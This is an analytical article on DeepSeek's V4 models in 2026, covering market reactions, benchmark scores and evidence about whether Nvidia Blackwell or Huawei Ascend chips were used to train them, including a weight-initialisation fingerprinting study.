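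Gordon reported that shares in two of DeepSeek's competitors, MiniMax and Zhipu (which trades as Knowledge Atlas), fell by more than 9 percent. Both had listed in January and were still up 370 and 700 percent from their offer prices, so shareholders had an obvious reason to sell and protect their gains. According to Wallstreetcn's *DeepSeek 'Shocks' Knowledge Atlas and MINIMAX-W, but JPMorgan Argues* (2026), JPMorgan analysts thought the fall was an overreaction. They reasoned that if Huawei's chips could serve a model of V4's size, every Chinese developer would eventually have more computing power and lower costs.

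Nvidia's shares rose 4.3 percent to a record close of $208.27, which made the company worth just over $5 trillion, according to Financial News' *Nvidia Hits Record High Again, Reclaims $5 Trillion Market Cap* (2026). They rose because Intel had reported much better earnings than analysts expected and said that AI was increasing demand for its chips. Intel's shares rose 23.6 percent, their best day since 1987, according to Choe's Associated Press report on the day's trading, *Intel’s blowout quarter just sparked its best day since 1987* (2026), which did not mention DeepSeek. V4 may have held Nvidia's shares back a little, but the effect would not have been visible in the price.

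In January 2025 Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion in value, according to Index.vn, and technology shares at one point lost $1 trillion in total. DeepSeek was little known then, but by 2026 the possibility of new competitors was "baked into valuations", the analyst Ivan Su told StratNews Global. Another analyst said the "wow factor" had come the year before. Oninvest also quoted Su on how much competition within China had intensified since R1, with Alibaba and ByteDance now offering open models too.

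V4 also gave investors less reason than R1 had to worry about Nvidia. R1 had raised the possibility that good AI might need fewer chips, but DeepSeek attributed V4-Pro's price to a shortage of high-end computing power, which does not suggest weak demand for chips. DeepSeek also disclosed no training cost for V4, so the press had no startling figure to report, and GPT-5.5 had just shown that American companies were still ahead.

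### V4 and its successors in late 2026

The April scores are now out of date. Artificial Analysis (2026) gave the finished V4-Flash 50 points on 31 July, the day DeepSeek released it. That was ten more than the April Flash and six more than the April Pro, a model more than five times as large. DeepSeek changed only the post-training to achieve this. The finished Flash scored one point below OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna and cost about 60 percent less per task, even after OpenAI cut Luna's price by 80 percent that day.

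These scores are hard to compare with April's because Artificial Analysis keeps making its index harder. The April Pro scored 52 at launch, 44 in the July comparison and 45 in Artificial Analysis' *DeepSeek V4 Flash 0420 vs DeepSeek V4 Pro 0424*. On a later version of the index, the August release of V4-Pro scores 23, about the middle of the range for comparable open models. The fall from 52 to 23 reflects only the change of scale, since the model itself had improved.

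Surge AI, which tests models on professional work, scored both versions of Pro on the same scale. The August release scored 59.7, up 10.6 points from the April preview and ahead of Kimi K3 at 56.5. Anthropic's Fable 5 led with 66.8, followed by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with 66.7. DeepSeek closed more than half the gap between its preview and those two models, but both American companies have since released newer ones.

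DeepSeek made stronger claims for V4.1-Flash in September, saying it beat Kimi K3 and Zhipu's GLM-5.3 on several tests of coding, hacking and office automation, and beat GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Opus 5 on some, according to China Economic Review's *DeepSeek launches smaller but faster AI model* (2026). Franzen reported that early outside tests suggested good value for money but no clear lead in ability. DeepSeek said the October update was faster, scored higher and gave shorter answers, according to Deccan Chronicle's *DeepSeek Pushes Out Updated AI Model It Says is Faster, Leaner* (2026). If so, DeepSeek has begun to reduce V4's excessive token use. But Ferreira (2026), in *Deepseek's latest AI model is smarter than ever*, found that V4.1-Flash was still more prone to made-up answers than its closed rivals.

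## What did DeepSeek and Huawei say about the chips?

DeepSeek did not say which chips it used to train V4. According to Reuters, Huawei said on launch day that its Ascend chips were used for part of the training of V4-Flash, the smaller model. Neither company said which chips were used to train V4-Pro. Both said far more about the chips that would run the finished models, and some news outlets treated those statements as if they were about training.

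### What DeepSeek left out

Baptista and Wang reported the omission for Reuters on the day of the launch. DeepSeek had been much more open about V3. In its December 2024 report on that model, it named the chip, said how many it had used and listed the hours for each training stage.

| | V3 report | V4 report |
|---|---|---|
| Training chip | Nvidia H800 | Not given |
| Number of chips | 2,048 | Not given |
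| Chip-hours for pre-training | 2.664 million | Not given |
| Chip-hours for all training | 2.788 million | Not given |
| Cost at $2 per chip-hour | $5.576 million | Not given |
| Tokens of pre-training text | 14.8 trillion | 32 trillion (Flash) and 33 trillion (Pro) |

Outsiders could check DeepSeek's figures for V3 against each other, but they can't do this for V4. For V3, dividing 2.664 million hours among 2,048 chips gives about 1,300 hours per chip, or 54 days, which agrees with DeepSeek's statement that pre-training took less than two months.

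*DeepSeek-V4*, DeepSeek's technical report, gives other details of the training, including the settings that control how much each step changes the weights and the number of tokens in each batch. It also says that keeping four parallel records of each token adds only 6.7 percent to the time of one stage in the training pipeline. DeepSeek must have timed that on particular chips, but the report doesn't name them.

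This silence fits the allegation, since a company that had trained its model on smuggled chips would be unlikely to disclose them, but DeepSeek also had other reasons to say nothing. Beijing had told Chinese firms in September 2025 to stop buying from Nvidia, so even lawfully acquired Nvidia chips could have been embarrassing. V3's low training cost had also helped set off a market panic and a year of hostile attention from Washington. Most American developers don't publish this information about their leading models either.

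According to Baptista and Wang, DeepSeek has acknowledged using Nvidia chips in general but has not commented on whether export bans covered them. DeepSeek did not mention chips in its English launch announcement. It ended the announcement by asking readers to rely only on its official accounts and added, "Statements from other channels do not reflect our views." The reminder did not name anyone, but it is a good reason not to treat anything Huawei said that day as a statement by DeepSeek.

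### The test on Nvidia and Huawei chips

DeepSeek mentions Huawei once in the technical report's account of its software. It describes a method for spreading V4's experts over many chips and writes that it "validated" the method on both Nvidia GPUs and Huawei Ascend NPUs (neural processing units, Huawei's name for this kind of chip).

V4-Pro is far too large for one chip, so its experts sit on many. In each layer, a token goes through four steps:

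1. The chip that holds the token sends it to the chips that hold its six chosen experts.
2. Each expert does a first round of matrix multiplication.
3. Each expert does a second round.
4. The results travel back, and the layer adds them together.

DeepSeek divides the experts into small groups, which it calls waves, so that chips can keep calculating while data travels between them. While a chip calculates one wave, the tokens for the next wave arrive and the results of the previous wave leave. If the software finished each step for every token before beginning the next, the processors would sit idle during these transfers. DeepSeek found that sending the data takes less total time than the calculations, so most of the sending can happen during the calculations.

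Whether all of it can depends on the balance between a chip's calculating speed C and the speed of its connections B. DeepSeek gives the condition as:

C / B ≤ V_comp / V_comm

V_comp is the number of operations a job requires, and V_comm is the number of bytes it has to send. In V4-Pro, sending one token to one expert requires 6hd operations, where h is the count of numbers that represent the token (7,168) and d is the expert's internal width (3,072). The factor of six comes from three matrices, with one multiplication and one addition per entry. The software sends the token out as 8-bit numbers, which take up h bytes, and back as 16-bit numbers, which take up 2h bytes. The ratio of V_comp to V_comm is therefore 6hd / 3h, or 2d, which is 6,144 operations per byte.

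Each gigabyte a second of connection speed is enough for about 6.1 trillion operations a second. A B200 running at its 8-bit peak of 5 quadrillion operations a second would therefore need a little over 800 gigabytes a second. DeepSeek advises chipmakers that connection speed beyond this ratio brings diminishing returns. This is useful to a company like Huawei, which has to decide how much of a chip to devote to connections.

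DeepSeek reports that the method made ordinary inference 1.50 to 1.73 times as fast as a good version without the overlap. The speedup reached 1.96 times on jobs where delay matters most, such as serving agents quickly or producing the many attempts that reinforcement learning needs.

DeepSeek's statement that it "validated" the method on both kinds of chip means that it tried the method on each and it worked. This tells us about DeepSeek's software but very little about V4's training run. The reported speeds are for generating text, and DeepSeek does not say which chips produced them. Its engineers could have run the Ascend test on a few borrowed machines that had no part in training V4. But they needed working access to Ascend hardware and a reason to spend time on it, which fits other reports of a long collaboration with Huawei.

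Some readers drew much broader conclusions from the passage. In Wang Zijing (2026), *国产化训练从 0 到 1 里程碑，战略意义大于性能意义*, an analyst at the Chinese brokerage Soochow Securities called V4 a milestone for training on Chinese chips. The report also recommended shares in Chinese chip companies. Wang Zijing credited the speedups to Ascend in particular and wrote that the method made it possible to train trillion-parameter models of this type on Chinese chips, neither of which DeepSeek claimed.

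### Clues in the code

DeepSeek published the Nvidia version of this software, called MegaMoE, but not the Ascend version. It wrote MegaMoE in CUDA, Nvidia's system for programming its chips. This shows that DeepSeek still develops for Nvidia hardware, which nobody doubted. Most outside developers who download V4 have Nvidia chips, so the CUDA version is the obvious one to publish.

To make training exactly repeatable, DeepSeek had to control the order in which a chip adds numbers, because computers round after each addition and a different order can give a slightly different total. DeepSeek says it did this in the backward pass, the part of training that works out how to change the weights, by giving each "SM" its own storage area. SM stands for streaming multiprocessor, Nvidia's name for a processor core on its chips. Inference has no backward pass, so DeepSeek must have written this code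 for training on Nvidia chips.

DeepSeek says it built V4's training framework on the one it had used for V3, which ran on Nvidia H800s. It also wrote many of V4's routines in TileLang, a programming language that can produce code for more than one maker's chips. Wang Zijing describes TileLang as a way to break free of Nvidia's CUDA. But DeepSeek still used Nvidia as the standard for checking its work. It says it matched TileLang's arithmetic to Nvidia's tools so that the results could agree, bit for bit, with hand-written CUDA code.

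On this evidence, DeepSeek probably did most of V4's training on Nvidia chips. These passages don't show whether the chips were Hopper or Blackwell, which matters because the official's claim was about Blackwell. The evidence for Blackwell in particular is in V4's weights.

### Are the 4-bit weights a sign of Blackwell?

DeepSeek published the weights of V4's routed experts in a 4-bit format called FP4, and most of the other weights in an 8-bit format called FP8. An FP4 number can take only 15 different values, so the files also include a scale for each small block of weights. V4-Pro's routed experts hold about 1.55 trillion parameters, which take up roughly 775 gigabytes at four bits each, half of what they would need at eight.

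V4's use of the 4-bit format FP4 does not show that DeepSeek had Blackwell chips, although Blackwell has circuits for 4-bit arithmetic and Hopper does not. DeepSeek says it introduced FP4 during post-training, so the format can't show which chips did the pre-training. It used quantization-aware training, which rounds the weights to 4-bit values as training continues so that the model adapts to the rounding. The 4-bit weights convert to 8-bit ones without loss, as Wang Zijing explains, so DeepSeek could reuse the 8-bit training software it had run on Hopper chips for V3.

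Huawei's newest chips also handle 4-bit numbers. Wang Zijing says that the Ascend 950 series supports MXFP4, the variant of FP4 in V4. According to *China Tech Firms Scramble for Huawei AI Chips after DeepSeek V4 Launch*, the 950PR, one of that series, is the only Chinese chip that can calculate in a "more compressed numerical format", presumably the same one. If the 4-bit weights are evidence of which hardware was used, they suggest Huawei about as strongly as Blackwell.

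V4 multiplies 4-bit weights by 8-bit inputs. DeepSeek writes that on existing hardware this has the same peak speed as multiplying two 8-bit numbers, and that future chips could in theory do it a third more efficiently. The remark about existing hardware might come from experience with Blackwell, but anyone could have made it from the peak speeds Nvidia publishes. The two peak speeds are also the same on Hopper, which has to convert the 4-bit weights to a larger format before multiplying them.

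The lightning indexer, the component that picks which earlier parts of a text V4 should attend to, is a somewhat better clue. Its attention calculations use 4-bit numbers, which DeepSeek says makes them faster. Only chips with circuits for 4-bit arithmetic get the full benefit, so DeepSeek seems to have designed V4 with such chips in mind. They could have been Blackwells, Ascend 950s or both, and DeepSeek may have planned to use them only for inference.

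The format doesn't tie V4 to any one maker's chips either. The Chinese news site Huanqiu reported in *智源 FlagOS 完成 DeepSeek V4 多芯片适配* that engineers at the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence converted V4-Flash to 16-bit numbers and got it working on at least eight kinds of chip, including Nvidia's and Huawei's.

### Huawei's claim about training V4-Flash

Hours after the release, Huawei engineers explained in a livestream how they had prepared their chips and software for V4. Chow and Chen report in *Huawei, DeepSeek strengthen China’s AI self-reliance with collaboration on V4 model* that the company said its whole line of Ascend supernodes was "fully adapted" to the model for inference. A supernode is a large group of chips connected closely enough to work as one machine.

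Baptista reported in a Reuters explainer on 24 April that, according to Huawei, its chips "were used for part of V4-Flash's training". The wording is Baptista's, and the explainer quotes Huawei directly only on its supernodes' support for V4. *DeepSeek unveils new AI model tailored for Huawei chips* (Baptista, Wang and Pan, 2026), a longer Reuters story that ran in the Jakarta Post two days later, puts the claim more broadly, as "some of the V4's training process". The narrower version is safer, because a reporter could easily shorten "V4-Flash" to "V4" but would be unlikely to add "Flash" without a reason.

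Without Huawei's exact words, it is unclear what "part" means. Huawei's chips might have done a large share of Flash's pre-training, or they might have trained one of the specialist models that DeepSeek later combined. They might also have only generated the many attempts that reinforcement learning needs, which is inference. DeepSeek could have done this on Ascend chips and updated the weights on Nvidia chips, and Huawei could truthfully have called it part of the training.

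Huawei's Ascend chips may have been fast enough for a bigger role. DeepSeek's researchers had put the Ascend 910C at 60 percent of an H100's performance. At that speed, 3,000 of them could have pre-trained Flash in about seven weeks, if the figure held for training and DeepSeek used the chips as efficiently as it had used H800s for V3. But in August 2025 there were reports that DeepSeek had tried to train a model on Ascend chips and failed, so it may never have got close to that efficiency.

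DeepSeek also says it wanted V4's calculations to match bit for bit in pre-training, post-training and inference. That is much harder with chips from two makers, which tend to round and add numbers differently. This is a small reason to doubt that DeepSeek split the main work between Nvidia and Huawei chips.

By July, a group that included Huawei had post-trained V4-Pro, the larger model, on at least 1,000 Ascend 910C chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model*, which attributed the news to the Shenzhen city government. The group adjusted all of the model's weights. *SLAI T-Rex* (2026), a July paper that apparently describes this work, lists memory shortages, slow communication between chips and inefficient code among the difficulties. The group did this after V4's release, so it isn't evidence about how DeepSeek trained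 the original, but it does make Huawei's claim about Flash easier to believe, at least if "part" meant post-training.

Huawei sells these chips and had an obvious interest in associating them with China's most famous AI model. But its claim was modest, and a company making something up would probably have chosen Pro, the model in the headlines, rather than Flash. DeepSeek probably used Huawei's chips for some of the work on Flash, most likely in post-training, but Huawei did not say how much.

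The claim also does not conflict with the allegation about Blackwell, because DeepSeek could have pre-trained both models on Blackwell chips and used Ascend chips for some of Flash's later training.

### Did DeepSeek say it trained V4 on Huawei chips?

Gordon wrote in Fortune on launch day that DeepSeek "said it used" Ascend processors to train V4. Baptista wrote the same day that DeepSeek had trained V3 and R1 on Nvidia chips but had not said whether it did the same for V4.

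Reuters was almost certainly right. Gordon gave no quotation or source for the statement. DeepSeek did not make it in the English announcement, and the technical report describes only a test of software on Ascend chips, which is different. The Fortune article came out after Huawei had spoken, so Gordon most likely attributed Huawei's claim to DeepSeek and left out the words "part of" and "Flash".

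DeepSeek may have made the claim only in Chinese. But Wang Zijing could read everything DeepSeek published in Chinese and wanted to show that V4 was a triumph for Chinese chips. An analyst with a statement from DeepSeek would surely have used it, and Wang Zijing did not cite DeepSeek for the claim. According to the chart about training in the Soochow report, Ascend took part in training Flash, and work to adapt Pro's training to Chinese chips was still under way. Wang Zijing credits the chart to a forum, 大国AI论坛 (roughly "Great Power AI Forum").

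Quartz's *DeepSeek is back with a new open-source AI model* (2026) described V4 in its full headline as "built on Chinese chips", but said further down that nobody knew how much of the training had used Huawei's chips and how much had used Nvidia's.

In February, the official predicted that DeepSeek would publicly claim to have trained the model on Huawei chips. DeepSeek made no such claim at the launch, so the prediction, as Reuters reported it, was wrong. Huawei made a weaker claim about the smaller model. But the official had named DeepSeek, and DeepSeek had just told readers to ignore other channels, which weakens any argument that Huawei was speaking for it.

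The failed prediction counts only slightly against the rest of the official's account. Reuters published it two months before the launch. If DeepSeek did plan to claim that it had trained the model on Huawei chips, it might well have dropped the plan after the story came out, because the claim would have led people to look for evidence of Blackwell chips.

The official also expected DeepSeek to remove technical indicators of American chips. The technical report openly discusses DeepSeek's use of Nvidia hardware, including CUDA and SMs, but does not name the chip model. If DeepSeek was concealing something, it was probably which Nvidia chips it had and where they were, because its use of Nvidia was already public.

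### Early access for Huawei

Much more is known about the chips that run V4. In late February, Reuters' sources said Huawei had a head start of several weeks over Nvidia and AMD, which had no early access. The head start probably lasted longer than the sources expected, because V4 came out about two months later. Nvidia and AMD declined to comment on the Reuters story, which The Standard carried, and DeepSeek and Huawei did not respond.

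Developers normally give chipmakers early access because a new model can run badly, or not at all, until engineers write routines for its design. V4 needed more of these routines than most models because DeepSeek had changed the attention step, the connections between layers and the number formats. Ben Bajarin, head of the research firm Creative Strategies, told Reuters that the effect on Nvidia and AMD would be minimal. He said few businesses run DeepSeek's models, and AI coding tools had cut such work from months to weeks. He thought DeepSeek's decision was probably part of a Chinese government strategy to disadvantage American hardware and models in China.

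The week before V4's release, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said on a podcast that it would be "a horrible outcome" for the United States if DeepSeek came out on Huawei's chips first. V4 worked on both Nvidia's and Huawei's chips from the day it was released.

### Which chips could run V4 at launch?

Several Chinese chipmakers had V4 running on the day of its release, according to TrendForce's *Huawei Ascend, Cambricon and Hygon Completed Day 0 Adaptation to DeepSeek-V4* (2026). TrendForce says only Nvidia had managed this before, and other chips usually lagged by months. *DeepSeekV4 1.6T Day 0 to Day 43 Performance Over Time* (Shan, Quilici and Chen, 2026) describes tests on American chips by SemiAnalysis, which measures how fast different systems run new models.

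| Chips | What ran at launch |
|---|---|
| Huawei Ascend A2, A3 and 950 | Pro and Flash |
| Cambricon | Pro and Flash |
| Moore Threads MTT S5000 | Pro and Flash |
| Hygon DCU | V4, without details of which model |
| MetaX, Baidu's Kunlunxin, Alibaba's T-Head, Iluvatar CoreX | Flash |
| Nvidia B200, B300 and GB200 | Pro, with the published 4-bit and 8-bit weights |
| Nvidia H200 | Pro, but with the weights in another format |
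| AMD MI355X | Pro, in 8-bit form and extremely slowly |

The entries for the American chips have better evidence behind them than those for the Chinese chips. Most of the Chinese entries list a chipmaker's announcement that it had finished its preparations, with no measured speeds. SemiAnalysis ran the American chips itself and kept testing them for six weeks.

TrendForce adds that Huawei supplied "training reference implementations", which are example programs that help customers fine-tune V4, or train the finished model a little further for their own purposes. These programs do not show which chips DeepSeek used to train the original model.

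The results on American chips partly support the report about early access, because they include mistakes one would expect from companies that first saw the model on release day. AMD's MI355X at first produced only one or two tokens a second for each user, which was too slow to be useful. AMD's engineers made it more than 100 times faster in the following month. Nvidia's inference program, TensorRT-LLM, could not run V4-Pro correctly because one routine was written for 4,096 numbers per token, as in Flash, whereas Pro uses 7,168. Nvidia's engineers removed the check that reported the mismatch but did not fix the routine. For more than a week, the program appeared to work with its default settings but produced corrupted output, until SemiAnalysis found the fault and supplied a correction.

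V4-Pro ran well on Blackwell chips from launch day with vLLM and SGLang, two free programs that many companies use to serve models. Nvidia promoted launch-day instructions for running V4 on Blackwell and said its GB200 system could produce more than 150 tokens a second for each user of V4-Pro. Somebody must have prepared the code for vLLM and SGLang before the launch. DeepSeek may have given the programs' developers early access, or Nvidia may have got early access after Reuters' story in February. Outsiders were running the model on chips they could lawfully use, so this has no bearing on whether DeepSeek trained V4 on Blackwell.

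Shan and colleagues conclude that DeepSeek designed V4 partly for inference, or running the trained model, on Huawei's Ascend chips. He Hui, who directs semiconductor research at the consultancy Omdia, told Baptista and colleagues that V4 was "a big deal for China's AI industry" because it showed that top Chinese models could now run on Chinese hardware. He Hui was also describing inference, which matters because a developer that can serve millions of users on Huawei chips can keep its scarce Nvidia chips for training.

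### Waiting for the Ascend 950

On launch day, Huawei said that supernodes based on the Ascend 950 would fully support V4, according to Pan, Baptista and Master (2026), in *Huawei Ascend supernode to support Deepseek V4*. But Chow and Chen reported that the two chips, the 950PR and 950DT, would become available only by the end of the year. Huawei offered only Flash on its own cloud service on 24 April and said Pro would follow within days, Huanqiu reported.

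In a note with its Chinese announcement, DeepSeek warned that V4-Pro's capacity was limited and forecast a lower price once Huawei's Ascend 950 supernodes shipped in large numbers in the second half of the year. The English announcement left both out. The note is DeepSeek's clearest public statement that its business depends on Huawei for serving customers.

V4-Pro's price did not follow that schedule. DeepSeek cut it by 75 percent in the spring, before the second half of the year, and made the cut permanent on 23 May. It did not say whether a better supply of Ascend 950s was the reason, according to Geo News (2026). In August, when Huawei's supernodes should have been bringing prices down, DeepSeek more than doubled the price of Pro's output. Demand may have grown faster than supply, or DeepSeek may have decided that it had been charging too little.

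## What do V4's published weights show about the chips?

The weights of both V4 models contain traces of Blackwell chips. Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the nonprofit Unemployment Labs, reported this on 12 November 2026 after examining the files DeepSeek had published. The traces date from just before training, when DeepSeek's software filled each model with random starting values. They match Nvidia's B200 or B300 for V4-Flash and its GB200 or GB300 for V4-Pro. This was the first technical evidence for an allegation made almost a year earlier.

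DePue has a stronger case for Flash than for Pro. For both models, the step from "started on Blackwell" to "trained on Blackwell" is an inference, though a good one.

### How a chip leaves a mark on the starting values

Initialisation fills a model with starting values. The values look random, but a pseudorandom number generator produces them, using a formula that turns one starting number, the seed, into a long series of others. The same seed and settings always produce the same series, so engineers can repeat an experiment exactly. PyTorch, the software most developers use to build models, uses a generator called Philox, as Owen (2026) explains in the Pickuma website's guide to the study, *What the Blackwell fingerprint in Chinese AI models means*.

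A large model needs billions of starting values, so the chip divides the work among many threads that run at the same time. Each thread has its own series of numbers, determined by the seed and the thread's position. All the threads write their first numbers in order, then their second numbers, and so on until the matrix is full.

Owen compares the threads to people writing numbers in a long row of boxes. With 48 writers, the first one fills boxes 1, 49 and 97. With 40, the first one fills boxes 1, 41 and 81. The first writer's numbers are the same in both cases, but most of them are in different boxes.

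The number of threads depends on how many SMs, or processor cores, the chip has. PyTorch launches threads in blocks of 256, and each SM on a Hopper or Blackwell chip has room for eight blocks, or 2,048 threads. For a large matrix, PyTorch fills every SM.

The last column of this table applies the thread counts to V4-Flash, which represents each token with 4,096 numbers.

| Chips | SMs | Threads | Rows of 4,096 numbers filled in one round |
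|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper: H100 SXM, H200, H800 | 132 | 270,336 | 66 |
| Blackwell: B200, B300 | 148 | 303,104 | 74 |
| Blackwell: GB200, GB300 | 152 | 311,296 | 76 |

Flash has a table with one row for each of its roughly 128,000 tokens. Suppose a single chip fills this table, row by row, as its first task. On a Hopper chip, the threads' first numbers fill the first 66 rows. The first thread then writes its second number at the start of row 67 and its third at the start of row 133. These two numbers go at the start of rows 75 and 149 on a B200, and rows 77 and 153 on a GB200.

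The general rule, with T threads and positions p counted from zero, is:

thread = p mod T

round = ⌊p / T⌋

The first line is the remainder after dividing p by T, and the second is the quotient, rounded down. Two chips with different numbers of threads put the same number in a position only if each line gives the same value for both chips, which happens only in the first round. Tables generated on a Hopper chip and a B200 from the same seed would therefore match in the first 66 rows and differ in the other 99.9 percent.

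The thread count also affects later matrices, because after filling one matrix, PyTorch moves the generator forward by an amount that depends on how many numbers each thread had to produce. A real run is more complicated than this example because developers usually split a model of V4's size across many chips.

### What survives training

Training changes nearly all of a model's weights, but it leaves two kinds of trace.

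A model's vocabulary usually includes tokens that never appear in the training text, such as those the developer has reserved for later use. Training may adjust the rows of weights for these tokens very little, leaving them almost exactly at their starting values.

Most other weights change a great deal, but Owen quotes DePue as finding a "weak but measurable relationship" between their final and starting values. Such a relationship is invisible in any one weight. It shows up only in the correlation across a very large number of them. If the candidate starting values have nothing to do with the model, the correlation will be close to zero, with a typical random error of 1/√n for n weights. The strength of a match is therefore roughly:

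z = r · √n

Here r is the correlation and z is the number of standard deviations, or sigma, by which the match exceeds random variation. A correlation of only 0.01 across 25 million weights comes to 50 sigma. V4-Flash has 284 billion weights, more than enough for such a test.

### Finding the seed

DeepSeek did not publish its seeds, so DePue had to search for them. His method had four steps:

1. Choose a seed and a thread count, and calculate the starting values they would produce.
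2. Compare those values with some of the published weights, and repeat this for other combinations.
3. Take the combination that matches best and test it, without any adjustment, on weights that played no part in the search.
4. Where possible, run PyTorch with that seed on a real chip and compare the results.

DePue tried about 6 trillion combinations, a small fraction of those a developer could have chosen, because PyTorch accepts about 18 billion billion seeds. The search can succeed because engineers tend to type in a short seed or keep the default. If a laboratory had chosen a long random seed, DePue might well have found nothing, so a failure to find a match is weak evidence about a model's hardware.

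With so many attempts, some combinations will match fairly well by luck. The chance that an unrelated combination exceeds z sigma is roughly e^(−z²/2), so among N combinations one would expect about N · e^(−z²/2) to do so. Setting this to one gives the approximate strength of the best accidental match:

z ≈ √(2 ln N)

For N = 6 × 10¹², ln N is about 29.4 and z is about 7.7. DePue's figure of about 8 sigma is consistent with this and slightly conservative.

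The strongest evidence for each of the six models that DePue linked to Blackwell ranges from 49 to 1,385 sigma. The weakest single test he reports reaches 20 sigma, and one would have to try about 10⁸⁷ combinations to expect a match that strong by chance.

Scores this high rule out luck, but a mistake in the test, such as a bug that leaked the right answer, could have produced them too. The checks on real chips and on models with known hardware are therefore more persuasive than the difference between 49 sigma and 1,385.

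### The results for V4

| Model | SMs | Chips that match | Confirmed on a physical chip? |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 132 | Hopper (DeepSeek had disclosed the H800) | Not needed to identify the chip |
| V4-Flash | 148 | B200 or B300 | Yes, on a B300 |
| V4-Pro | 152 | GB200 or GB300 | No |

For Flash, DePue took the seed from the search and ran standard PyTorch on a B300. This reproduced 461 of 469 selected rows of weights with a correlation above 0.99, and 445 of them matched bit for bit, according to the Russian computer security site SecurityLab in *Шесть нейросетей выдали тайну, которую их разработчики предпочли не раскрывать* (2026). DePue could not recover the same values on an H100. The eight rows that did not exceed 0.99 may belong to tokens that appeared occasionally in training.

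The highest sigma figure in the study probably comes from this test. If each row holds 4,096 numbers, 469 rows hold 1,921,024, whose square root is about 1,386. A nearly perfect correlation would therefore give about 1,385 sigma.

The bit-for-bit match of 445 rows is hard to explain unless DePue found the real seed and layout. It is stronger evidence than a faint correlation would be. The test can't distinguish the B200 from the B300, because they have the same number of SMs.

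DePue did not do the same for V4-Pro, whose result rests on the search and the tests on held-out weights. Moonshot's Kimi K3, which also matches 152 SMs, gives that result some indirect support. DePue reproduced all 13 of K3's surviving rows on a physical GB200, which shows that real chips of this type produce the layout he was looking for.

### Checks on other models

Developers had publicly named the hardware for 24 of the models DePue examined, and his method agreed with them every time. For example, Nvidia's technical report says one phase of Nemotron-3 Ultra's training used the GB200, and the model's weights match 152 SMs.

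A perfect score on 24 models is good but not overwhelming evidence for the method, because a method that was wrong 12 percent of the time would still get all 24 right about once in 20 attempts. The answers were also public, so DePue could have known them beforehand.

The pattern among Chinese models is reassuring in a different way. DePue found Blackwell layouts in six models:

- DeepSeek's V4-Flash and V4-Pro
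- Moonshot's Kimi K3 and K3.1-Pro
- MiniMax-M3
- Ling-3.1-flash, from Ant Group

K3.1-Pro has the same seed as K3 and may just be K3 with more post-training, so these are really five separate cases.

A software change shared by all recent models would not explain the method's results, because the newest models that DePue could read from Alibaba, Zhipu, Tencent, Xiaomi and StepFun all match Hopper. So does Ant Group's Ling-3.0-flash, released in August 2026, four months after V4. Ling-3.1-flash followed in October and matches Blackwell. Companies getting new chips at different times would explain this pattern.

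Meituan, a Chinese delivery company that also develops AI, says it trained LongCat-2.0 entirely on specialised chips that are not graphics processors. DePue found no Nvidia fingerprint in that model. This is expected if Meituan's statement is true, but a seed outside the range searched would have given the same result.

### Could another chip have left the same traces?

Hopper chips can't explain the results, because even one with every SM switched on has only 144 SMs, fewer than either layout in V4 uses.

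AMD is a more serious possibility. PyTorch also runs on AMD's chips, and DePue confirmed that an MI300X set up to use 148 or 152 of its processing units produces the same layouts. To tell the two makers' chips apart, he used a calculation that they perform slightly differently. In V4-Flash, he found 377 values where the two results differ. The published weights matched Nvidia's result for 363 of them and AMD's for none.

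The same test could not settle the question for Pro or the other four models. It depends on tiny differences, so it probably needs starting values preserved to the last digit. DePue considers AMD very unlikely for these models because a laboratory would have had to set up a whole cluster in an unusual way. This argument is a little weaker for Pro, because 152 is exactly half of the 304 processing units in an MI300X, and a developer might have a reason to split a chip in two.

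DeepSeek's own software is better evidence that V4 wasn't trained on AMD chips, because its engineers wrote the training code for Nvidia chips. AMD's MI355X could also barely run Pro at launch, which would be odd if DeepSeek had just spent months training the model on AMD chips. AMD's advanced chips are also restricted from export to China, so the AMD explanation would contradict the official's statement about Blackwell but wouldn't clear DeepSeek of using restricted hardware.

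Anyone who knows the method could also fake a fingerprint. The search involves calculating what various chips would produce, and DeepSeek could have used the same calculations to make a model look as if it had started on a B200, though it had no reason to fake evidence against itself.

DeepSeek had a much better reason to remove evidence of American chips than to add it. In February the official expected DeepSeek to remove technical indicators of those chips from the model. If it tried, it missed the unused rows. 445 of them were still intact in the published files, although DeepSeek could have overwritten them with fresh random numbers in minutes. It most likely didn't know that the rows could identify a chip. The official may have had other indicators in mind, so the intact rows show only that any clean-up was incomplete.

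Now that DePue has published the method, laboratories can easily avoid leaving such clear traces by generating the starting values on an ordinary processor or choosing an unpredictable seed. The method also needs published weights, so outsiders can't apply it to closed models.

### Did Blackwell chips also do the training?

A laboratory could generate the starting values on one machine, save the file and train the model on another. DePue therefore writes that the fingerprint "supports, without proving" the inference that Blackwell chips were used for training, although he also writes that the six models read "as Blackwell-trained".

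There are good reasons to infer that a model was trained on the same kind of chip that generated its starting weights. Training software normally generates these weights on the chips that will train the model, since doing it elsewhere takes an extra step. The 24 models with known hardware support both this inference and DePue's method. Their developers disclosed the chips used for training, while DePue detected the chips that generated the starting weights. If laboratories often used different kinds of chip for the two steps, some of the 24 results should have disagreed with the disclosures.

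Flash and Pro have different layouts, one matching 148 SMs and the other 152. If DeepSeek had prepared both models on a single Blackwell test machine, one would expect them to have the same layout. The difference suggests that DeepSeek started each model on the system it intended to use for that model. Starting a model on Blackwell and then moving it to slower Hopper chips for two months would also be a strange choice for a company that complained of a shortage of computing power.

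There are reasons for caution in inferring the training chips from the weights. DeepSeek put unusual effort into making its training exactly repeatable, so it might have saved one set of starting values and reused it on different machines. Developers also change hardware partway through training. Moonshot's Kimi K2.7-Code, released six weeks before K3, has weights that match Hopper except for a small part that matches the B200 or B300. Moonshot evidently started the model on Hopper and added something to it on Blackwell.

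The fingerprint is set when a model's weights are first created, and further training doesn't replace it. R1 and any other model that DeepSeek made by training V3 further would match Hopper, as V3 does, even if DeepSeek had done all of the later training on Blackwell. DePue's results therefore can't show when in 2025 DeepSeek first got access to Blackwell chips, or which chips it used for V4's post-training.

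DeepSeek most likely used Blackwell chips for most of the pre-training of both Flash and Pro. The official had said only that DeepSeek trained its model on Blackwell, and this evidence supports that statement for both models.

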